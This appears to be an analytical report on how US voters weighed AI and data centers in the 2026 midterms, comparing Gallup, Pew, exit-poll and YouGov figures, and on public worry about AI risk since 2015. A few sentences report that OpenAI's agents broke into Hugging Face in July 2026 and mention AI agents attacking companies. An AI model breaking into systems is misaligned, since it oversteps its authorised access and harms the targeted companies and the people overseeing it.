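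People disagree over how much the ballot questions on data centers reveal about attitudes toward AI. Angela Huffman, who organized against a project in Upper Sandusky, said she objected to the industry's disregard for local communities, not to AI in general. Shaunna Thomas of the super PAC Guardrails Alliance told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that people in her group's research were most opposed to data centers built specifically for AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were against having a data center nearby. Some residents may oppose a project because of AI and others because of noise or a higher water bill, and a yes-or-no vote can't separate these reasons.

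### Whether AI helped Democrats win

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many people in politics attributed the result partly to AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the issue was "certainly a factor" and that the slogan "beat China" had failed where Republicans needed it. Alex Bores, who had lost his own primary in June, called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Joynes's view carries more weight because Bores had a motive to see the result as a vindication.

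Tech Oversight argued that campaigns test messages carefully before they spend money on them, so more than a hundred Democratic campaigns must have found that this one worked. This is good evidence of what strategists believed. But a message that does well in a test can still have little effect in a race full of other ads, and campaigns also copy each other.

One argument against giving AI much credit is that so much else was hurting Republicans. Trump was unpopular, prices were high, and the war with Iran had led to a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Even Hot Air, which thought opposition to data centers might have changed turnout significantly, considered gas prices, Hormuz and weariness with Trump more important. Keith Durkin, the professor who directs the institute behind the Ohio Northern poll, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to draw "a direct causal line" from data centers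 to candidates' defeats. He thought the issue was tied to household costs in general. Few voters chose AI when pollsters asked them to pick one issue.

Comparing Ohio and Georgia gives the skeptics some support. Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, and Brown won it by about 5, a swing of 16 points. Trump carried Georgia by 2 points, and Ossoff won it by 18 if The Nation's figure is close to the final count, a swing of 20. Brown made data centers one of his main subjects, while Ossoff talked mostly about corruption and health care. The comparison suggests that a Democrat could gain just as much in 2026 without relying on the issue. It can't show that data centers failed to help Brown, because Ossoff was a sitting senator with far more money than his opponent.

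A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with similar Democrats who didn't. That would be difficult because, by Tech Oversight's count, nearly every close Senate and governor's race had ads against data centers, which leaves few similar candidates for comparison. Candidates in the safest seats would be a poor substitute.

Technology stocks fell after the election. Hot Air quoted a report that the Nasdaq, the main American technology index, lost about $2.5 trillion in one day. Investors were reacting to what Democrats might do with power, so the fall doesn't show why Democrats gained it.

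Data centers can't be the main explanation for a swing that reached from Georgia to Texas, but they could have decided individual races. Brown beat Husted by 4.9 points in Ohio. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the issue could account for Brown's victory if it moved about one Ohio voter in 40 from Husted to him. That is plausible after $28 million in ads that Republicans never answered on the air, though nobody has shown that it happened.

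## How voters ranked AI against other issues in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, 1%, 44% or 56% of Americans treated AI as an important issue, depending on how pollsters asked.

Every month, Gallup asks adults by telephone an open-ended question about the most important problem and reports the answers in a table, *Most Important Problem*. In September, 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "Advancement of computers/technology", its closest category to AI. The July poll of 1,200 adults had a margin of error of four percentage points (Gallup, 2026).

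Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote for Congress. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important. These voters were among 5,062 adults Pew surveyed from 28 September to 4 October (Pew Research Center, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026).

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that 23% of voters in the exit poll called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, which together make up the 56%. The poll covered more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026).

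| | Gallup | Pew | Exit poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | US adults | Registered voters | People who voted in the midterms |
| When | September | 28 September to 4 October | The weeks up to 3 November |
| Task | Name the country's most important problem | Rate the importance of each issue to your vote | Say how big a factor each issue was in your vote |
| Subject | Technology | AI | AI and data centers |
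| Result | 1% named it | 44% very important | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Highest result | 30%, government and poor leadership | 84%, the economy | About 90% crucial or major, corruption and the cost of living |

### One exit poll with seven publishers

The exit poll results that NBC, CNN, CBS and AP published under their own names are easy to mistake for separate polls, but they all came from a single survey that the research firm SSRS conducted for them and for ABC, Fox News and MS Now. According to SSRS (2026), this was the first general election in a decade in which the networks and AP worked together. In the elections between, AP and Fox News had a separate survey, so a surprising result in one survey could be checked against the other, which was not possible in 2026. The news organizations also write the questionnaire together, according to SSRS's (2025) methods statement for the previous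 year's poll.

NBC's 56% and CBS's "over half" are therefore the same finding. Any small differences between outlets probably come from rounding or from when each one published, because SSRS adjusts the results as officials count more votes.

News reports described the question in three ways. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* said that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin wrote only "data centers", and CBS News wrote "AI data centers". The first description is the most accurate, because the question joined the two subjects. A programmer who expects AI to take her job could answer "crucial", and so could a farmer who has no opinion about AI but doesn't want a data center across the road. The poll can't separate these answers, so the 56% is not the share of Americans who voted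 on AI.

### Why the percentages differ

Other issues have gaps as large as the one between 1% and 44%. The next table matches ten of Pew's issues with the nearest category in Gallup's table.

| Issue | Named it without a list (Gallup, September) | Very important to their vote (Pew, October) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 31% | 84% |
| Democracy | 3% | 73% |
| Health care | 3% | 68% |
| Education | 1% | 62% |
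| Immigration | 10% | 59% |
| Crime | 1% | 52% |
| Abortion | 1% | 46% |
| Guns | Under 0.5% | 45% |
| AI (for Gallup, technology) | 1% | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 1% | 41% |

A result of 1% is therefore quite normal for an issue that around half of voters call very important. It no more proves that Americans don't care about AI than similar results prove that they don't care about education or crime. Gallup's question identifies the two or three subjects that dominate people's thinking well, but it hardly distinguishes between the rest.

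Results also differ between the two methods when the same pollster uses both. Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October to rate 11 issues, and 50% called health care extremely important to their vote, the same share as for the economy, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. A few weeks earlier, only 3% had named health care when Gallup asked people to come up with a problem themselves.

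Gallup's figure shows that very few people thought of AI first. It probably also shows that few thought of it second, since respondents could give more than one answer and the September answers add up to 133%. Some people who were worried about AI may have been counted in other categories. But only 1% of respondents named unemployment in September, and less than 0.5% each named corporate corruption and energy. Even if all of those answers were about AI, the total would be only a few percent. The cost of living, at 13%, is the only large category that might include concern about AI, since some of those people may have been thinking of electricity bills.

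AI ranked eleventh on Pew's list, but it was virtually tied with abortion (which 46% called very important), gun policy (45%) and the size of the federal government (43%). It was clearly behind crime and ahead of issues around race and ethnicity (36%).

The difference between Pew's 44% and the exit poll's 56% has at least three possible causes. The exit poll's figure combines two answers, and only 23% chose "crucial". The exit poll also asked about data centers, which many people disliked for separate reasons, and it covered people who had actually voted, after a month of heavy advertising on the subject. A pollster could measure the effect of adding data centers by randomly assigning each wording to half of a sample. Without such a test, the difference doesn't establish that AI became more important to voters during October.

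AI trailed the leading issues in both surveys, with the economy 40 points ahead in Pew's and the cost of living about 34 points ahead in the exit poll. Results from other surveys were mostly similar. In an AP-NORC poll described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI. The Free Press Journal reported that in Wisconsin, where campaigns spent heavily on data center ads, voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

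Among pre-election polls, AI did best in Emerson's September poll. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* reported that AI regulation was among the most important factors Emerson tested, along with jobs, tariffs, gas prices, immigration and the war with Iran, which came first. NDTV also warned that the polls used different methods. AI does better on a list of specific policies like tariffs than on one that includes "the economy" and "the future of democracy".

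Pew also asked registered voters an open-ended question: which one issue would they most like to hear the congressional candidates in their district talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*)? Unlike Gallup's wording, this left room for voters who think AI will become dangerous only in the future, such as in ten years. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. The economy had 29%, including 15% for the cost of living, and government ethics had 9%. The 2,779 voters answered between 6 and 12 July, before most of the summer's news about AI systems breaking into companies, so AI's share might have been somewhat higher in October.

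### Change during the year

Gallup repeats its question every month, so the results are a rough check on whether that news changed people's answers. In the first seven months of 2026, technology stayed below 0.5% except in April, when it reached 1%. It was at 1% again in August and September.

That is a rise after the July break-ins, but in a sample of 1,200 it could mean a change from five people to seven. The question can detect real shifts. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February, just before the war with Iran, to 8% by April. The share naming immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February, then was back down to 8% in May. The break-ins, the paused training runs and the warnings from company heads produced no comparable shift in the share naming AI.

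AI could still have become more important to people without becoming the first problem they think of. Only repeated ratings would show such a change, and Pew gave no earlier figure for AI, though it compared several of its other 2026 ratings with those of 2022. Pollsters clearly did start asking about AI. Gallup left it off its list of 22 issues in 2024, but in 2026 both Pew and the news organizations behind the exit poll included it.

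Senior congressional staff had not expected voters to put AI near the top. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in November. Only 6% included AI and data centers (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Staff could also misjudge voters, however. Only 5% chose voting rights and democracy, but the state of democracy came second when exit poll respondents picked their top issue from a list.

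### Opposition to data centers

Many more voters opposed data centers than based their vote on them. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that 76% of voters in the exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community, while 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. So at least 20% of voters opposed a local data center but did not consider the issue a major factor. The share is probably higher, because some of the 56% surely supported data centers or cared mainly about AI.

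Other polls are consistent with the 76% figure. A pre-election poll cited by EconoTimes found that 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. CBS News found majorities against new data centers in every state with a competitive Senate race, and in cities, suburbs and rural areas.

Pew asked registered voters whether they liked or disliked political leaders who support building data centers nearby, and let them answer "neither."

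| | Dislike | Of these, dislike a lot | Like | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 61% | 43% | 8% | 31% |
| Supporters of Democratic candidates | 75% | 58% | 5% | 20% |
| Supporters of Republican candidates | 44% | 26% | 14% | 42% |

(Pew counted the strong dislikes as a share of all voters in each row, so 58% of Democratic supporters disliked such leaders a lot.)

This helps explain why candidates in both parties attacked data centers and hardly any defended them. A Republican candidate who supported a local data center would please 14% of Republican voters and displease 44%. But nearly as many didn't care either way, and some of those displeased were only mildly annoyed. That may be why most Republican voters who opposed a local data center still voted for their party.

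CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those who expected it to help society were more open to a data center nearby. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for a fear of "being replaced by AI", energy prices, and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

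His account is plausible, but the two opinions could be linked for other reasons. People angry about a data center's water use may come to dislike the technology inside it, or distrust of large companies could produce both opinions. When CBS News asked about the effects of data centers earlier in the year, the skeptics' main concerns were the environment and local resources. More respondents thought data centers were good for local tax revenue than bad for it, so many had evidently considered the centers' local effects as well as their purpose.

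### Neither party had the public's confidence on AI

In July, Daniller and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on each of 12 issues. On AI policy, 22% agreed with Democrats, 23% with Republicans and 51% with neither. The budget deficit had the next highest share agreeing with neither party, at 33%.

Voters did not clearly trust either party more on AI in July, so neither could expect to gain just by drawing attention to it. Democrats would have gained far more from campaigning on health care or the environment, since they led by 14 points on each.

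This may have changed by November, at least for data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the separate exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group that had spent the year urging candidates to campaign on energy costs.

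The two polls are hard to compare because they covered different people and different subjects, and because results depend heavily on whether a pollster lets people choose neither party. In a mid-September poll by the New York Times and Siena, 51% trusted Democrats more on the economy and 45% trusted Republicans more, according to The Straits Times' *From affordability to AI, the Issues driving the US Midterms* (2026). Only 4% didn't choose a party, whereas 25% in Pew's July survey agreed with neither party on economic policy. Still, a real shift toward Democrats would not be surprising after so much Democratic advertising about data centers.

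Democrats may also have won people's trust on data centers without winning it on AI. A promise to make a technology company pay for its own power plant gives voters little information about what a party would do about job losses or loss of control over AI.

### Whether the issue won votes for Democrats

AI mattered more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. In Pew's survey, 54% of those who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. In the exit poll, voters who called AI and data centers crucial favored Democrats 66% to 31%.

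Nazzaro and Frazin wrote that opposition to data centers "helped carry Democrats to victory in key races", and Chow (2026) also argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that it had helped to shape key contests. The 66–31 split does not prove this, because the same split could have appeared even if the issue had not changed any votes.

The split in the exit poll could arise simply because people who already planned to vote Democratic were more likely to call AI crucial. Pew's numbers illustrate this. In July, 43% of registered voters preferred the Democratic candidate for the House and 37% the Republican. If 54% of the Democratic group and 34% of the Republican group call AI very important, those respondents make up about 23% and 13% of all registered voters. Democrats therefore lead by about 65% to 35% among voters who have a preference and call AI very important. That is close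 to the exit poll split, even though the calculation assumes that nobody changed their vote.

Democratic voters also tended to rate issues in general as more important, giving higher ratings than Republicans to 12 of Pew's 16 issues. On average, 59% of Democratic supporters and 46% of Republican supporters called an issue very important. Given that 13-point difference, more than half of the 20-point gap on AI would be expected for any issue on the list. The two groups were closer in how they ranked AI, which came ninth among Democratic supporters and twelfth among Republican supporters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats also tended to rate issues as more important in Gallup's October ratings.

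People tend to find issues more pressing when the other party is in power. In 2022, with Joe Biden as president, 92% of Republican voters and 65% of Democratic voters told Pew that the economy was very important to their vote. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 82% of Republican voters and 88% of Democratic voters said so. Some Democrats who called AI crucial may have been objecting to a president who championed the industry.

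Voters' feelings about Trump predicted their vote much better than their feelings about AI. In Pew's July survey, the 49% of registered voters who strongly disapproved of him preferred Democrats by 76% to 5%, while those who approved very strongly preferred Republicans by 88% to 2%. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", based on the same exit poll that produced the 56%. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, The Free Press Journal reported, but the surveys suggest the opposite.

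Roughly six in ten voters called Trump a factor, which Yao could point out was not much higher than 56%. But voters were answering a different question about Trump, which was whether they meant their vote to support or oppose him. In July, about 42% of registered voters had told Pew they would be voting against him. No comparable figure exists for people who meant to vote against AI.

When the research group More in Common asked people after the election why they had voted as they did, most rated the cost of living as the most important issue, according to The National Memo's *Poll* (2026). Republicans also ranked it first, followed by immigration. In the exit poll, people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, and majorities of women, young voters and Latinos, all groups that had moved toward Trump in 2024, called the cost of living crucial. Only 23% of all voters called AI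 and data centers crucial.

The movement of voters between the parties also suggests that AI had a limited effect on the result. The National Memo reported that only about 6% of Republicans voted for a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024. Democrats gained more from their lead among independents, from young voters, and from Republicans who stayed at home. WHYY reported that voters with household incomes below $50,000 had also moved away from Republicans, which is consistent with prices influencing their vote.

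If AI won votes for Democrats, it therefore probably did so among independents or by leading some Republicans not to vote. Exit polls are poorly suited to detecting the second effect because they don't interview nonvoters. A survey that questioned the same people in the spring and after the election could do better, by showing whether people who came to care about AI changed their voting plans more than similar people whose concern didn't grow. The August survey described in The Conversation, which linked opposition to data centers with support for Democrats, is still the best evidence that some votes shifted, although it questioned people only once.

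## How public worry about AI risk changed from 2015 to 2026

Few pollsters asked voters to rate AI's importance before 2026, but some had for years asked people how worried they were about it. Answers are comparable over time only if the question's wording stays the same, and Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, notes that such data on AI are rare. The few repeated questions show that Americans' general concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Fear of job losses rose again by 2026. Fear that AI will end the human race was about as common in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, after a dip in between.

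### The jump in 2023

The best-known question comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for the whole period. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

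| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The whole increase came between Pew's surveys of mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The December survey, conducted about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, found almost no change from the year before, but by August the share had risen 14 points. Between the surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, and experts published the open letter calling for a pause in AI training and the statement about extinction. Pew's data can't separate the effects of these events, but they suggest that ChatGPT's release did not alarm people immediately. In a smaller pair of surveys, reported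 in Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), the share of adults with a positive view of AI's effects fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023.

Since 2023 the overall share of people concerned about AI has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center (2026) puts the latest survey's margin of error at 1.8 points, so the two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 may be noise. Although the overall share was steady, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group by a clear margin in 2023, but by 2026 only people over 65 were more concerned.

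The question also does not measure how worried people are, so someone who was mildly uneasy about AI in 2023 and terrified of it by 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

### Monmouth's questions from 2015 and 2023

Monmouth University Poll (2023) reports the longest comparison. The university telephoned 1,005 adults in April 2015 and 805 in January 2023. A research firm had already asked one of the questions in 1987.

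| Answer | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do society more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | – | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt people's quality of life | – | 54% | 56% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | – | 44% | 55% |

Americans were already pessimistic about AI and jobs in 2015, when the technology was far less capable. The Monmouth University Poll's 2015 report quoted a computer scientist, Richard Scherl, who saw "a huge gap between what machines can do and human-level intelligence". Of the four answers, only worry about humanity's existence had become more common by 2023. It rose 11 points, which is too much for sampling error alone to explain, even with the 2023 poll's 5.7-point margin of error. The share who were *very* worried rose from 16% to 25%.

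Monmouth finished its interviews on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before either of that year's expert warnings, so at least some of the rise in existential worry came before the warnings. With only two readings, it is impossible to say when. Publicity about AI is an obvious but incomplete explanation. The share of people who had heard "a lot" about recent developments nearly tripled to 35%, but they were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

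Since 2016, the polling firm YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, but by 17% in mid-2023, just after the extinction statement, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). It was the only cause whose share rose in those 15 months. The share of Britons who wanted their government to have realistic plans for threats from robots and AI also rose, from 27% in 2016 to 64%.

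The increase in Britain fits the timing of the expert warnings better than Monmouth's results do. However, YouGov was polling in the week when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was reassuring the public about the warnings, so some of the increase could have been a short-lived response to the news. The warnings did not persuade more Britons that extinction was near. About one in ten thought extinction likely in their lifetime, the same as the year before.

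### Fear that AI will end the human race

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans more directly how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The first survey, in April 2023, sampled 20,810 adults less than two weeks after the open letter (YouGov, 2023). Later surveys had between about 1,100 and 2,000 respondents.

| Date | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
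|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 45% |

The November 2023 figures are from YouGov (2023), and the low of 36% is from MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported the survey. YouGov (2025) gives both 2025 figures, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest. With margins of error around four points, the fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both probably real, but the one-point difference between the first and last surveys is too small to indicate a change. People were no more likely to say they feared extinction at the end of those three years than at the beginning, even though AI systems had improved enormously.

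The decline in 2024 is consistent with people reacting to the news. Extinction warnings were on front pages in spring 2023 but had mostly disappeared from them by late 2024. The recovery is harder to explain, because other worries grew at the same time. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about AI-made deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and worries about dependence on technology, loss of creativity and less face-to-face contact each grew by five points. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

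In spring 2025, Americans seem to have become more negative about AI in general rather than more afraid of extinction. The data center boom and the House of Representatives' recent vote to bar states from regulating AI may have contributed, but YouGov did not ask people for their reasons. By April 2026, the same measures had barely changed since June 2025. Concern about deepfakes was still at 63%, and 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society.

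### Fear for jobs

Most Americans have expected AI to destroy jobs for as long as pollsters have asked. That share grew between 2024 and 2026, and workers also became more afraid for their own jobs, at least according to Gallup.

| Question | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years (Gallup) | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years (Pew) | 64% | – | 71% |
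| Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 22% (2023) | 20% | 27% |
| Workers who are concerned that AI could cost them their job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% (2023) | 35% | 36% |

Gallup (2026) found that the share of people expecting fewer jobs grew most among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in a year. Pew figures reported by McClain and Park show a similar rise in that age group, from 61% in 2024 to 73%. Young people's growing concern about AI in general may therefore have a lot to do with work, since many of them are looking for a first job.

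*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers with this fear rose seven points in one year, as much as it did between 2021 and 2023, when it went from 15% to 22%. Gallup asked about technology, not AI specifically, but no other technology obviously explains such a large increase since 2025.

Workers' answers to a similar-sounding YouGov question hardly changed. One possible reason is timing, since YouGov's latest survey ended on 2 April 2026 and Gallup published its results in mid-September. YouGov (2026) also found that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, 63%, did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026. If workers became more anxious mainly in the spring and summer of 2026, YouGov's surveys would have missed the increase. YouGov's question is also broader, because it includes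 lost hours and pay. A worker who already expected shorter hours in 2023 could have come to fear losing her job without changing her answer.

Personal experience explains little of this fear. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 74% of adults said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and only 2% said it had happened to them. People are also much more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In Gallup's data, 79% expected fewer jobs nationally, but 27% of workers were worried about their own.

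### Whether importance rose after worry leveled off

Polls mostly suggest that Americans became worried about AI in 2023 and stayed about equally worried until 2025. Pew's measure of worry was flat over that period, Gallup's measure on jobs fell two points, and workers polled by YouGov were as concerned in mid-2025 as in mid-2023. YouGov's measure on extinction fell and then recovered. The exception is the share expecting AI to be bad for society, which rose 13 points in the six months to June 2025.

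The later rise in AI's importance to voters is unproven, because there is no earlier rating to compare with Pew's 2026 rating of AI as an election issue. Candidates and advertisers paid more attention to AI from late 2025 onward, and voters may have followed them.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) shows that voters' worry about AI is only loosely connected to how important they consider the issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters around the beginning of June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

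Subtracting 25 from 27 leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. They are roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, barely more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high. Rounding could change the comparison with figures this small, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made voters little or no more likely to rank it as a top issue. Jain's interpretation is that these voters "don't care", but they might think that politicians can't prevent the disaster or that it is too far off to affect this year's vote, or they might have given the pollster an answer they don't act on.

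### After the break-ins of July 2026

The best polling series on general worry about AI (Pew) and on extinction risk (YouGov) do not cover the summer's biggest AI news, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Pew's latest interviews ended on 28 June, and YouGov's latest survey on extinction is from the spring.

One poll question covers the period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The March survey had found more people seeing harm than before, so opinion had worsened by March and then held steady through the break-ins and the paused training runs. But the question is about daily life, and someone could be alarmed by AI agents that attack companies and still expect AI to be useful at home.

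Other polls suggest that the news did have an effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern in a survey for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar trend that month. Both surveys followed a burst of warnings, including a call by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to slow the pace of AI development. As in 2023, pollsters will need to repeat the questions in a quieter period to find out whether the increase lasted.

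The newest American polls mostly use questions that pollsters have not asked for long. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that month, 57% said AI was bad for society, while respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for people personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

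These polls also point to a growing gap between the parties. In 2025 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In the September survey for The Economist, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The AP-NORC poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump had spent September calling the warnings a hoax, which gave voters a partisan reason to discount them or take them seriously. The questions differ from the one in 2025, though, so part of the gap may already have existed.

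### Which harms people fear most

In April 2026, YouGov asked each respondent about ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15. It also asked every respondent a separate question about the end of the human race. The table shows six of the 15 effects and the extinction question.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
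| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Extinction ranks well below even the least feared of the 15. Other polls found a similar pattern. In the ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase inequality, compared with 33% for human extinction. Clearer Thinking, a site that runs psychological studies, ranked 16 worries about AI, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were clearly ahead of the other 13.

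Job loss is harder to rank among the public's concerns about AI, because it came second in the ABC poll but eleventh out of 15 on YouGov's list by the share of people who were very concerned. People can be fairly sure that AI will eliminate jobs without being very worried about it, particularly if they are retired or think their own work is safe.

Neither list includes harm to children, although candidates campaigned on it. The closest figure comes from a YouGov poll about technology in general, which found that 79% of Americans were concerned about its effects on children's development, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation and 41% who were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

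Loss of human control can rank near the top or bottom of people's concerns depending on how the pollster describes it. Less oversight of decisions was the second most common strong worry on YouGov's list. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

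Public worry about AI covers much more than catastrophe. A person who wants human oversight may be thinking of an insurer that lets software reject claims. It would be a mistake to count everyone with such concerns as worried about a lasting loss of human control, or to count only those who say they fear extinction.

Catastrophic risk rose relative to other public worries about AI before 2023 but has not clearly done so since. In Monmouth's polls, the share of people who thought AI would hurt jobs exceeded the share worried that it could threaten humanity's existence by 28 points in 2015 and 18 points in 2023. Since then, more people have come to expect job losses, while worry about extinction has returned to its 2023 level.

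The public also still ranks AI below older dangers. In Britain in 2023, far fewer people saw AI as a likely cause of extinction than nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) or pandemics (29%). In April that year, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans the British question two years later, nuclear war again led (55%), followed by climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

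### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms

After the extinction statement in 2023, some critics argued that talk of a distant catastrophe would distract from harms AI was already causing. The journal Nature made this case in an editorial that June. If the critics were right, people who hear about extinction should become less worried about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

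Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about different harms.

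The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more. With so many participants, a large drop in worry about immediate harms would have been hard to miss, but a very small one could have gone undetected.

Polls also suggest that fear of human extinction and fear of more immediate harms from AI were not displacing each other, since both rose. In Monmouth's polls, worry about humanity's existence rose 11 points, while the share expecting harm to jobs rose by one. In YouGov's surveys from March to June 2025, concern about extinction grew by six points and strong concern about deepfakes by five.

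These results do not settle the whole dispute. Reading a few headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Many of the critics were also thinking of politicians and journalists, whose time is limited. A voter can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but time a parliamentary committee spends on one is not available for the other. Issues also compete for weight in a voter's decision, and an experiment that measures worry can't detect that competition.

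### How wording changes the answer

In 2026, between 27% and 73% of Americans feared that AI would destroy humanity, depending on the question.

| Poll | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
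| ABC, October | A high risk of human extinction due to AI | 33% |
| Jain, June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The Politico figures come from Blaze News, a conservative outlet. Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American super PAC network, conducted the poll. The 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the total is 37%, close to the ABC result.

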